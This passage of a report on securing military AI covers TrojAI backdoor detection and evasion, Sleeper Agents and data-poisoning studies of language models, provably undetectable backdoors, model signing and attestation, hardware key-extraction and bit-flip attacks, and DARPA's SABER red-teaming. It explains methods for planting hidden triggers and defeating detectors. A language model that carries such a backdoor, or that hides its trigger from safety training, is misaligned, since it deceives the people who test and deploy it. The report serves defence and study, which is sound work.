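### Rebuilding the trigger

A force that buys a finished model may never see its training data. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started its TrojAI programme in 2020 with such buyers in mind. Test teams led by NIST trained large batches of models, some clean and some with backdoors. Research teams then submitted software that had to detect which previously unseen models had backdoors. Reese and colleagues wrote the programme's final report.

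The most successful approach was trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger by optimisation. *Neural Cleanse* was an early version. For each label t, the program looks for a patch that will turn any picture into a t. It adjusts a pattern p and a mask m, which is 1 where the patch covers the picture and 0 elsewhere, to make this sum small:

average of L(f((1 − m)·x + m·p; w), t) + λ × (size of m)

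The second term favours small patches, and λ sets how strongly. Suppose the program needs a patch of 900 pixels to make the model label every picture "tank" and 1,100 pixels for "launcher", but only 40 for "lorry". The small patch suggests that someone has taught the model a shortcut to "lorry".

The search takes much longer with object detectors because a picture contains many boxes and any of them could be the target. In one TrojAI round, teams had ten minutes to scan each model, but existing scanners took 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, a program from one of the research teams, picks out the most suspicious pairs of labels and searches only those, which takes a few hundred seconds. On 594 detectors, about half of them with backdoors, its average accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for adapted older methods.

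The table gives the best trigger-inversion result that Reese and colleagues list for some of the rounds.

| Round | Models' task | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Detecting objects | 0.96 |
| February 2023 | Detecting objects, with more varied models and data | 0.93 |
| February 2024 | Spotting malicious network traffic | 0.71 |
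| April 2024 | Generating text (large language models) | 1.00 |

These scores are better than they would be against a careful enemy, partly because clean models also have weaknesses that look like backdoors. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may take grass as a sign of a cow, and a patch of grass will then work much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural Trojans. In object detectors, patches that exploit them can succeed more than half the time. A reconstructed copy of a planted trigger may do only slightly better, at 50% to 70%, so the two are hard to tell apart.

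A commander may not care whether a weakness was planted or arose naturally, since an enemy who finds a natural one can use it too. The difference matters when the force has to decide whether to retrain the model or investigate the supplier.

An attacker can also design the backdoor to defeat the search. Trigger inversion searches by following gradients, which works best when patches similar to the real trigger also have some effect. GRASP, an attack devised by one of TrojAI's teams, trains the model so that such patches have much less effect, and the gradients no longer lead to the trigger. Large or variable triggers also hinder the search, because it assumes a small, fixed one.

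### Learning what infected models look like

Another approach is to train a second model to recognise backdoored ones, using whole models labelled "clean" or "backdoored" as training examples. Some versions use only statistics of the weights, so they are fast and need no test images. Others give each model some ordinary inputs and record how it responds.

One team tried this on software agents that had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. For each scene, it measured how small changes in the input altered the agent's choice of action and its estimate of how well it was doing. Clean agents reacted strongly to lava, while backdoored agents did not treat it as something to avoid. A classifier trained on these measurements to tell the two apart reached an AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 in new surroundings without retuning.

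That method needs many examples to learn from. For one set of road-sign classifiers, NIST built 288 networks, half of them with backdoors. A force buying a single detector from a single supplier would have to build its own collection of networks, guessing which triggers the enemy might use. Many of TrojAI's backdoor-detecting classifiers also fitted the conditions of one round too closely and did worse after changes as minor as a different learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Weight statistics became less useful as models grew, because a backdoor changes only a tiny part of a large network.

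An inspector can also look at activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. A linear probe takes the activations h at one layer and learns a direction v and a constant c so that v·h + c is positive when a backdoor is active and negative otherwise. TrojAI's researchers found that probes worked well on language models, often best in the early and middle layers, though the results depended heavily on how the backdoor got into the model. To train a probe, the inspector needs examples of the backdoor in action, which a buyer checking a suspect model usually doesn't have. Sparse autoencoders don't need such examples. They are designed to split activations into separate meaningful features, but they had trouble isolating the backdoor.

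### Language models and later safety training

The perfect score for language models in the table deserves some caution. One of the methods behind it, BAIT, looks for the sentence the backdoor makes the model write rather than for the trigger. A model trained to answer a trigger with one fixed sentence gives each word of that sentence an unusually high probability once the first word is in place. BAIT tries every possible first word and checks whether a long, high-probability sentence follows. Across 125 models, including some that the team trained itself, its average AUC was 0.98.

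BAIT would probably miss a backdoor that makes a model leave launchers out of summaries, because every summary is different and there is no fixed sentence to find.

Less reliable backdoors are also harder to detect. TrojAI's language-model round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often, the results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, the same kind of test lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05. But an enemy may be content with a backdoor that works one time in three if hundreds of launchers carry the mark that triggers it.

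*Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed that a backdoor in a language model can survive the standard training developers use to make models safe. Researchers trained models to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws into code when it gave 2024. The backdoor was most persistent in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

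Those researchers planted their backdoors deliberately, after the models' initial training. The evidence is mixed on whether backdoors from poisoned web text persist. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* found that a gibberish backdoor survived with only 0.001% of the training text poisoned, but a backdoor for bypassing safety rules persisted less well. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, and that how quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They describe the earlier findings as inconclusive, and their own do not settle the question.

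Reese and colleagues describe large language models as "a security crisis" and consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for them. TrojAI hardly went beyond models with seven billion weights.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better inspection methods might close some of these gaps, but there is a mathematical limit to what inspection can do. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors are impossible to find efficiently, provided that certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. "Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. For every test T that runs in a reasonable time:

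| Pr[T flags a clean model] − Pr[T flags a backdoored model] | ≤ ε

The number ε becomes negligible as the attacker's secret key gets longer. Such a test flags clean and backdoored models almost equally often, so its result is useless for telling them apart.

The paper has two main constructions. One works for any classifier but assumes that the inspector can only submit inputs and look at outputs. The attacker adds a small program to the model that checks whether certain details of the input, such as the lowest bit of some pixels, contain a valid digital signature. If they do, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. The inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the clean one. The proof assumes only that unforgeable signatures exist, which secure internet communication already relies on.

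An inspector with the weights might notice a signature checker inside a launcher detector. The other construction avoids this problem, but only for a simple type of network. The network's first layer has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the last layer. Each unit in the first layer computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the input. The attacker draws the random weights so that adding one secret pattern to the input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the model's answer.

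The attacker then follows the normal training procedure on unaltered data. Someone who has all the weights and all the training data still has no efficient way to tell that the random numbers were rigged. This proof needs a stronger assumption, that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. Solving it would mean solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The paper gives a similar result for another simple network, which assumes that finding a sparse pattern in noisy data is hard.

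The theorem proves only that some backdoors are undetectable, and TrojAI's detectors did find many ordinary ones. When the inspector has the weights, the proof covers simple networks rather than the deep ones that drones use, though nobody has proved that deep networks are safer. Both constructions require an attacker who controls the training, such as a dishonest supplier, rather than someone who can only add pictures to a public collection.

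To use the signature backdoor, an enemy has to set exact bits in the image file. Nobody can do that by painting an object that a moving camera views from 100 metres away. The backdoor is a more realistic threat to software that receives files, such as a tool that sorts satellite images from many sources.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Although the theorem rules out efficient detection, a force could still clean every model it receives, infected or not. Reese and colleagues say that work by Goldwasser and others showed this could be practical, and TrojAI turned to removal in its later years.

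For some problems, there is even a proof that removal works. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan set out several cases in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). The easiest to follow is a model that should compute a linear function g. For any input x and any random r:

g(x) = g(x + r) − g(r)

If the model is meant to compute a linear function, the user can avoid giving it an input x that may contain a trigger. The user instead gives it x + r and r, where r is random, and subtracts the answers. Each of these inputs looks random on its own, so the attacker has no control over what the model receives. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, each subtraction is wrong at most 2% of the time, and the chance that most of 15 independent subtractions are wrong is less than one in a billion. The user does not need to know whether the model has a backdoor. However, recognising launchers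 is far from a linear function, and no comparable rule connects a photograph of a launcher with the same photograph plus a random image.

Without such a rule, engineers have to rely on methods that work in experiments. One method, Selective Amnesia (SEAM), retrains the model on clean images with random labels until it loses both the backdoor and the ability to do its proper job. SEAM then restores that ability by training the model on a small set of correctly labelled images. Engineers can use SEAM without knowing the trigger, but they need some images they can trust.

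TrojAI scored repairs of classifiers by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (accuracy after repair / accuracy before)

A repair that cut the attack's success from 90% to 9% but lowered accuracy from 96% to 84% would score 0.9 × 0.875 = 0.79. In a round on image classifiers, deleting suspicious weights scored 0.52. The best listed method, which corrects the model's activations while it is running, is given two scores, 0.97 and 0.94. It left the attack working about 7% of the time, so in a comparable detector roughly one marked launcher in 14 would still go undetected. Its designers trained it on models known to be infected, so a force using the method would again need a source of such models.

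The 2022 paper discusses randomised smoothing as a defence. Smoothing can disrupt triggers that depend on tiny changes to the input, but it does little against a painted square. Further training may not remove a backdoor either, because the paper also shows how to build backdoors that survive additional gradient descent.

A force could shut out a dishonest supplier by drawing its own random numbers and training its own model on images it had collected and checked. Few forces can do this for every system. Liezenga and colleagues point out that military developers use public data and pretrained models because working without them takes an extremely long time and is sometimes impossible.

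## How can a force show that the approved model is the one running?

After a force tests and approves a detector, the weights file still has to get from the contractor's computers to every drone that will use it. A supplier, a depot technician or an intruder on the network could alter or replace the file on the way. Showing that each drone loads the approved file is easier than finding a backdoor, because the check is a file comparison.

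### Hashes and signatures

The comparison relies on hash functions, the one-way calculations also used for Galileo's keys and cameras' signed pictures. One common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight from 0.0500 to 0.0501 changes about half of those bits. There is no known way to make an altered file with the approved hash that is much better than trial and error, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or 10⁷⁷. Two engineers can therefore check whether their copies of a detector with millions of weights match by reading each other the 64-character hash over the phone.

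Someone who can replace the weights can usually also replace a hash stored beside them, so the contractor signs the hash and the drone checks the signature against the file it received.

The contractor's signature shows who produced the file but not whether the force accepted it. The force therefore adds its own signature after testing, and the drone loads only files that have it. An old version with a known weakness still has a valid signature, so the signed record also needs a version number. The drone should reject any file with a lower number than its current version.

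Engineers often convert a model before installing it, for example by rounding 32-bit weights to 8 bits so that they fit a small processor. Conversion changes nearly every weight, so the new file's hash will not match the original's. The force has to sign the converted file, and also test it, because an attacker can build a language model that behaves well at full precision and badly after rounding, as *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) showed.

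### Signing a whole model

A large model is usually a folder of files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a free tool for signing such folders. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, by Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, announced it in April 2025. The tool hashes every file and lists each file's path and hash in a manifest (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*). The developer then signs the manifest.

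According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a user verifying a model has to name the signer they expect. Otherwise, an attacker could sign a replacement model with their own key, and the signature would be valid. Sigstore, one of the signing services the tool supports, normally records signatures in a public log. This makes secret signing harder but would also reveal that a force has new models. The tool also works with private keys and certificates that a force issues itself.

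OpenSSF (2025) followed the tool with a specification for the signature format, crediting contributors at companies including Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Intel. It considers signing especially important because the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it. The same is normally true in defence procurement.

A signature on the finished model doesn't record what went into it, so developers also keep component records that list the data sets, the pretrained model they started from and the software they used. If someone discovers that a public image collection contains poisoned pictures, a force with good records can look up which of its detectors used that collection. But a supplier can leave things out. Sharif notes in an internet draft, which is an individual proposal rather than an agreed standard, that the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, document a model's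 history without any cryptographic way to verify it. A supplier's signature on the record proves only that the supplier wrote it.

### What US agencies and Congress ask for

American agencies recommend many of these measures for training data. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, covers defence contractors and owners of national security systems. It recommends that they:

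- hash data sets to detect changes in storage or transmission;
- sign the original data, and have whoever makes a later change sign the new version, using signatures that quantum computers are not expected to break;
- log where data came from and every change to it, in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite;
- consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data.

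The word "known" limits that certificate's value, because a supplier who has never noticed the 100 marked launchers in its training set can sign it honestly. If the pictures were discovered later, investigators could still use the ledger to trace who added them and when.

The guidance is advice, but Congress has since put legal duties on the Pentagon in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department until 16 June 2026 to adopt a security policy for all its AI systems. The policy has to address model tampering, supply-chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", in which a weights file contains code that runs when a computer opens it. Congress also asked for a report on gaps in existing security by 31 August.

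The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), extends to contractors and requires a security framework that covers data poisoning, tampering and insider threats. The Pentagon must write the resulting practices into its procurement rules. The section explicitly lists model weights and training data among the things to protect. The most capable systems face the strictest requirements, but the Pentagon also has to weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing development. Neither section mentions hashes, signatures or attestation, so the strength of the protection will depend on the rules the Pentagon writes.

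### How a drone reports what it has loaded

If an intruder replaces the program that checks signatures on the drone, the replacement can accept any file and report success. Measured boot deals with this by hashing each piece of software before it runs, starting with code that nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory.

That first code hashes the next program, the bootloader, and sends the hash to a security chip. The bootloader then does the same for the operating system, which in turn hashes the detector program and its weights. The chip combines the hashes in a register, r:

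new r = Hash(old r, Hash(component))

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, and the register resets only when the device restarts. A malicious bootloader could record false hashes for everything it loads, but it cannot remove its own hash, which the fixed code has already recorded.

Attestation lets someone else check the register:

1. The verifier, for example a ground station, sends the drone a fresh random number.
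2. The security chip signs the random number together with the register's value, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's or the force's certificate for that chip.
4. It checks that the random number is the one it has just sent. Otherwise a tampered drone could replay an answer it recorded before the tampering.
5. It compares the register with the value that the approved software and weights would produce.

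A tampered drone could still pass the random number to an untampered one and return that drone's answer as its own. The verifier therefore needs to know which chip belongs to which aircraft, and attesting over a cable with no other drone connected helps. The force also has to keep its list of approved values up to date, because a legitimate update to any component changes the value in the register.

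### Drones without a link, and drones in enemy hands

Many drones lose contact soon after launch, and then nobody can send them the random number used in attestation. A crew can instead attest the drone on the ground just before take-off, which shows what it had loaded at that moment. A restart in flight would require a new check.

The security chip can do that check itself through a method called sealing. The force encrypts the weights, and the chip holds the decryption key and releases it only when the register has the approved value. If someone has changed the software, the register differs, and the drone cannot decrypt the detector. A force that uses sealing has to decide what the drone should do then, because a drone that cannot run its detector over enemy territory is also a loss.

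An enemy who captures a drone can have months of physical access to its hardware, which a network attacker never has. If all drones share one signing key, an enemy who extracts it from a single wreck can forge attestations for the whole fleet. Giving each drone its own key limits the damage, provided the force notices the loss and revokes the key. Keys that expire at the end of a mission also protect against unnoticed losses, but the force then has to issue new ones before every flight.

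A captured drone that still runs the approved software will pass attestation even while the enemy controls what is in front of its camera, so the enemy may not need to extract anything from it.

Three research papers published in autumn 2025 demonstrated cheap physical attacks on trusted execution environments, processor features that isolate a program and encrypt its memory so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. The researchers placed a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory. *Battering RAM* used a board that cost about $50 to build. *WireTap* and *TEE.fail* each used under $1,000 of equipment to extract the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. An attacker with those keys could sign false statements that would pass verification. *TEE.fail* extended the attack to attestations for NVIDIA's AI processors.

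The key extraction worked because the processors, to save time, always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. Someone who watches the traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually work out the key. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against such physical attacks.

These attacks need physical access to a server, so guards and locked racks are a reasonable defence for a decision-support system in a military data centre. The attacks don't transfer directly to drone chips, which have different designs. But a wrecked drone gives the enemy the same kind of access, so designers should assume that a determined state will eventually extract the key.

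### When weights change after loading

Attestation covers the weights at the moment the drone loads them, but they can still change in memory afterwards, even if the file stays the same. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory cells so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in a neighbouring row. Kiribuchi and colleagues include Rowhammer among their eleven main types of attack on AI, although MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of such attacks, has no entry for it.

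One bit can matter a great deal because of how computers store fractions. Many models use 16-bit weights, in which five of the bits make up an exponent E, ten make up a fraction m, and the last gives the sign:

weight = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

For a weight of 0.05, E is 10. Flipping the highest bit of E raises it to 26, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, to about 3,277. In the simple detector with 10,000 pixels, a real launcher scored +3. With this one faulty weight, a mid-grey pixel alone would add more than 1,600 to the score, and the detector would report a launcher in nearly every picture.

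*GPUHammer* (2025), by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar at the University of Toronto, demonstrated the attack on several standard image classifiers running on an NVIDIA A6000, a graphics card used for AI. In the worst case, flipping a single bit cut accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%, the score expected from random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories.

The attacker had to run a program on the same card as the model. This is plausible on a shared server, but much less so on a drone that runs only the force's own software. A detector that suddenly fails on everything is also easy to notice. A hidden fault would be worse, and *TBT* (2019) found that flipping 84 chosen bits out of 88 million could plant a backdoor in one small classifier. The Toronto team produced only eight flips, in places the hardware largely determined, so their experiment falls short of planting such a backdoor.

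Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, and NVIDIA recommended switching it on. According to the Toronto team, doing so slows the model by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the card's memory. The force can also hash the weights in memory again during the mission. At 500 megabytes a second, hashing a 100-megabyte detector takes a fifth of a second and will show any change since the last check.

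### Proofs and spot checks on outputs

If headquarters receives an output from a computer it can neither inspect nor attest, it could ask for a proof that the approved model produced that output. The computer's operator first publishes a value that, like a hash, commits the operator to one set of weights. The computer then returns each output with a proof that those weights produced it from the given input. In a zero-knowledge version, the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, so a supplier can keep them secret.

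Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose a computer claims that multiplying matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns, gives C. Doing the multiplication again takes about a billion steps. The checker can instead pick a random list of numbers r and test whether:

A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about three million steps. If C is wrong and the random numbers come from a large enough range, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems apply related random tests to every layer of a network.

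Producing the proof is the slow part. *zkLLM* (2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion weights. *zkPyTorch* (2025) reported 2.2 seconds per picture for an image classifier called VGG-16, and a drone camera records 66 frames in that time. It also reported about 150 seconds per token for the language model Llama 3, so proving a 200-token summary would take more than eight hours. Researchers keep finding faster methods, but at these speeds a force could prove only a few important outputs, and only where it can wait.

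Recomputation is simpler when headquarters has its own copy of the weights. It picks a random share q of the outputs and runs the approved model on the same inputs. If a substituted model gave k wrong outputs, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If a substitute model gives 300 wrong answers, checking a random 1% of outputs has a 95% chance of catching at least one. If it has a backdoor that makes it misbehave on only 10 marked launchers, the chance falls below 10%. Comparing the model's raw scores as well as its labels helps, because a substitute's scores will usually differ a little even on ordinary pictures. But processors vary in how they round numbers, so the comparison has to allow small differences, and a very similar model might pass.

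A drone can store its frames and outputs for checking after it lands. This won't stop a bad strike on that flight, and a drone that never returns may leave nothing to check.

### Could the supplier change the model?

So far, this section has assumed that the supplier has no further role after handing over the model file. In 2026 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, argued in court that a supplier might interfere after delivery. It had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its Claude language models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

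*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, traces how the department's argument changed. The table draws on both that order and Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), which covers a filing in a parallel case in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Side | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Department | Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations |
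| 17 March | Department | Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off |
| 24 March | Department | The risk lies in model updates |
| April | Anthropic | It has no visibility, control or "kill switch" after deployment |
| By August | Department | Real-time access is not its "true concern"; a poisoned update is |

Anthropic's head of public-sector business gave evidence that the company only provides the model to the department or a main contractor. According to this evidence, a deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or see what users ask it. Anthropic also cannot patch it like ordinary software, so an update means replacing the whole model. The executive had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the department offered no evidence against these claims, and the court treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

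That finding applies to the government version, Claude Gov, as the department had deployed it. Anthropic's commercial version has safeguards that can sometimes intervene during use. The monitoring in Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can change it or switch it off, so a force has to know who hosts the model as well as who made it.

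On 27 August the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It observed that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected, and that the department had conceded Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, applying a different law, ruled for the department by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That fear concerns how Anthropic builds Claude, rather than remote access to a copy already in use. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

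The department's change of argument matters for verification because hashing can reveal changes to a deployed model but cannot show whether an update is poisoned. To detect changes, the department could have the host hash the weights and attest the result. A poisoned update would have a new hash, as any update would, and the supplier's signature on it would be valid. The department and its cloud providers do test each new Claude model before use, and the court noted that the record contained no explanation of why testing would be insufficient. One reason, according to research on backdoors, is that tests rarely include the secret trigger, but this applies to any supplier of an opaque model.

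The same limit applies to the drone's detector. If the contractor unknowingly trained it on the poisoned launcher pictures before the force approved it, the detector would miss every launcher with a yellow square, even though every file would match the manifest, both signatures would be valid, the drone would pass attestation before take-off, and a proof would confirm that the approved weights produced each label.

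## What can testing and proof establish about how a system will behave?

A detector that misses every launcher marked with a yellow square can pass every file check, so a force also needs evidence about how the approved model behaves. Most of that evidence comes from trials, and even a long run of successes cannot show that the failure rate is zero.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the force flies the drone past a launcher n times and the detector reports the launcher every time. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate, p, comes from the same calculation as the limit on the printed decal that failed 21 times in a row:

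(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With no misses in 300 trials, the bound is just under 1%. If the detector misses once in the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the force needs about 470 trials in total, with no second miss, to bring it back to 1%.

Supporting a claim that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes 30,000 test flights without a failure, or about four years at 20 flights a day. A simulator can run that many trials overnight, but the resulting limit on the failure rate then applies only to simulated launchers. Even a 1% error rate would mean ten wrong recommendations an hour at the 1,000 an hour that an official claimed for Maven.

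The trials also have to be independent. If the crew makes 30 passes at each of ten sites and the result depends only on the site, the force has ten independent results rather than 300, and the bound from the exact formula is 26%.

### When the conditions change

Trials measure an average over the conditions in which the force held them. If a share q of the trials took place in condition c, where the failure rate is p, then:

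failure rate in the trials = Σ q_c × p_c

In war, the enemy can change how often each kind of scene occurs. Suppose that one scene in 10,000 on the test range contains something like the yellow square, and that the detector always misses the launcher in those scenes. They add only 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate, and 300 trials have a 3% chance of including one. If the enemy then paints the square on every launcher, the detector misses all of them. Testers can't solve this by trying more marks. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from a study of AI testing for the US Air Force, calls testing against every possible trigger intractable.

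Weather and terrain change the mix of conditions the drone meets, even when no enemy interferes. If 15 of the 300 trials took place in snow, those 15 clean results support only a failure rate below 18% in snow. If none took place in snow, the trials set no bound for it. The study also lists slower changes, such as dirt building up on a sensor or an update to the sensor's own software. It adds that models cannot reliably detect when an input is unlike their training data, so the drone may give no warning that it has flown beyond the conditions of its trials.

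Updating the detector restarts the trial count at zero, because the 300 trials tested the old weights. Engineers should run the recorded images from those trials through the new model, which takes minutes and will show whether it has become worse on the same scenes. The results are weak evidence about new scenes, especially if the developer has since trained on the recordings. A force that needs a new model every few weeks to keep up with enemy camouflage probably can't fly another 300 trials each time.

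### Red teams and SABER

Because the enemy will choose the conditions the system faces, testers can use a red team, a group that plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail. The National Academies study recommends red teams for the Air Force's AI, and DARPA's SABER programme is trying to build one for the battlefield.

Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, set out its hypothesis in a briefing for would-be contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025). It holds that a red team with the latest attack techniques and tools can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. That is hardly a daring prediction. The harder part is the mix of attacks, which DARPA abbreviates to PACE:

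- physical attacks, such as printed patches and decoys;
- adversarial AI, which uses knowledge of the model to design an input that fools it;
- cyber attacks on the computers that store, train or run the model;
- electronic warfare against the sensors and data links.

Bastian's briefing claims that nobody had combined all four before. DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), uses "AI kill chain" for a sequence of steps that ends with the AI failing. For example, a team might break into a vehicle's computer, copy the weights, use them to design a patch and lay the printed patch on the vehicle's route. Another of DARPA's examples is more worrying for testers because no number of clean trials on test ranges would reveal the attack. An attacker gets into the store of images used for retraining and poisons them so that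 the model does badly in one environment "while still performing well on test ranges".

SABER's red team has to make the AI itself fail. It is allowed to hack into a vehicle and alter the AI's weights or the camera feed so that the vehicle steers wrongly, but it is not allowed to hack the steering directly. SABER excludes generative AI, so it will not test language models that summarise intelligence.

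The programme has two exercises, each lasting nine months.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous rotary-wing drone |
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
| Expected sensors | Camera, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar | Camera, thermal |
| The red team tries to | Reduce the vehicle's average speed | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |

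Each exercise has four experiments of at least a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The government team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to set a baseline. The team gets no passwords or model weights in advance, according to the call for proposals. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) is less strict, with levels of access that vary between experiments from white-box to "hidden-box".

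DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. DARPA wants the score to rise 10%, 20% and then 40% above the baseline over each exercise.

The team could meet those targets without doing any more damage. Suppose the three weights are equal and the first experiment gives P = 0.9, T = 0.8 and C = 0.7, for a score of 1.25. If the team then halves the time and cost but still slows the vehicle by only 10%, the score rises 45% to 1.82. Faster, cheaper attacks matter in war, but anyone deciding whether to field the vehicle should look at P separately.

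Three awards are public. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports awards of $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin and $3.9 million to BAE Systems. In May 2026 Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead the work on physical attacks. DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but the award notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates BAE's contract to 1 February 2026. If the 24-month schedule began then, the first exercise would have started in June 2026 and the drone exercise would follow in March 2027.

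DARPA does not appear to have published any results. It may never publish much, because participants need security clearances and DARPA must approve any paper before submission. The programme isn't meant to produce defences, although the red team will share what it learns with the systems' developers.

A successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists. If ten attacks fail, the 3/n formula still cannot be used to bound the failure rate, because it assumes trials drawn at random from the conditions of use, and the red team's ideas are not a random sample of the enemy's. The enemy may also have had a year to practise on a captured drone.

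### The office that checks the tests

The FAQ lists the Pentagon's operational test office first among SABER's intended users. The office, formally the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, those conditions include interference by an adversary.

Bastian's briefing described large gaps in the resources available to such an office. The Pentagon had no test ground where red teams could attack AI systems, no proper guidelines for certifying the teams, and no adequate tools or established tactics for them. The National Academies study called for red teams and testers to work closely together and warned against neglecting conventional security. Break-ins through ordinary software and networks may be a larger risk than the newer attacks on models.

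Two months after Bastian's briefing, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo of 27 May 2025 cut the Pentagon's test office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number later rose to 45. A table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, GAO, adds up to only 89 posts before the cut. It may leave out two directorates that the test office abolished, one of which covered emerging technologies.

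The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing or been cancelled, so not all of the drop is a loss of scrutiny. But the remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes, often in fields they didn't know. Military Times also reports gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which is needed to judge a test against spoofing. The office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route that the Pentagon increasingly uses. Auditors found a higher risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented faults, though they did not identify a case where this had happened.

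Outsiders can now check less of the office's work, because in August 2026 it removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The Pentagon said enemies could use AI to assemble unclassified details from the reports into a map of American weaknesses, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*. That fear is reasonable, since a report on which patches fool a drone would help anyone who wanted to fool it. But Congress created the office because the services had an interest in fielding weapons even when they tested badly, and publication made bad results harder to ignore. The watchdog group POGO has put copies of the older reports online.

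### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification avoids sampling altogether. An engineer describes a region X of possible inputs and a set S of safe outputs, and a program tries to prove that:

f(x; w) is in S for every x in X

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers stored precomputed advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers. They trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

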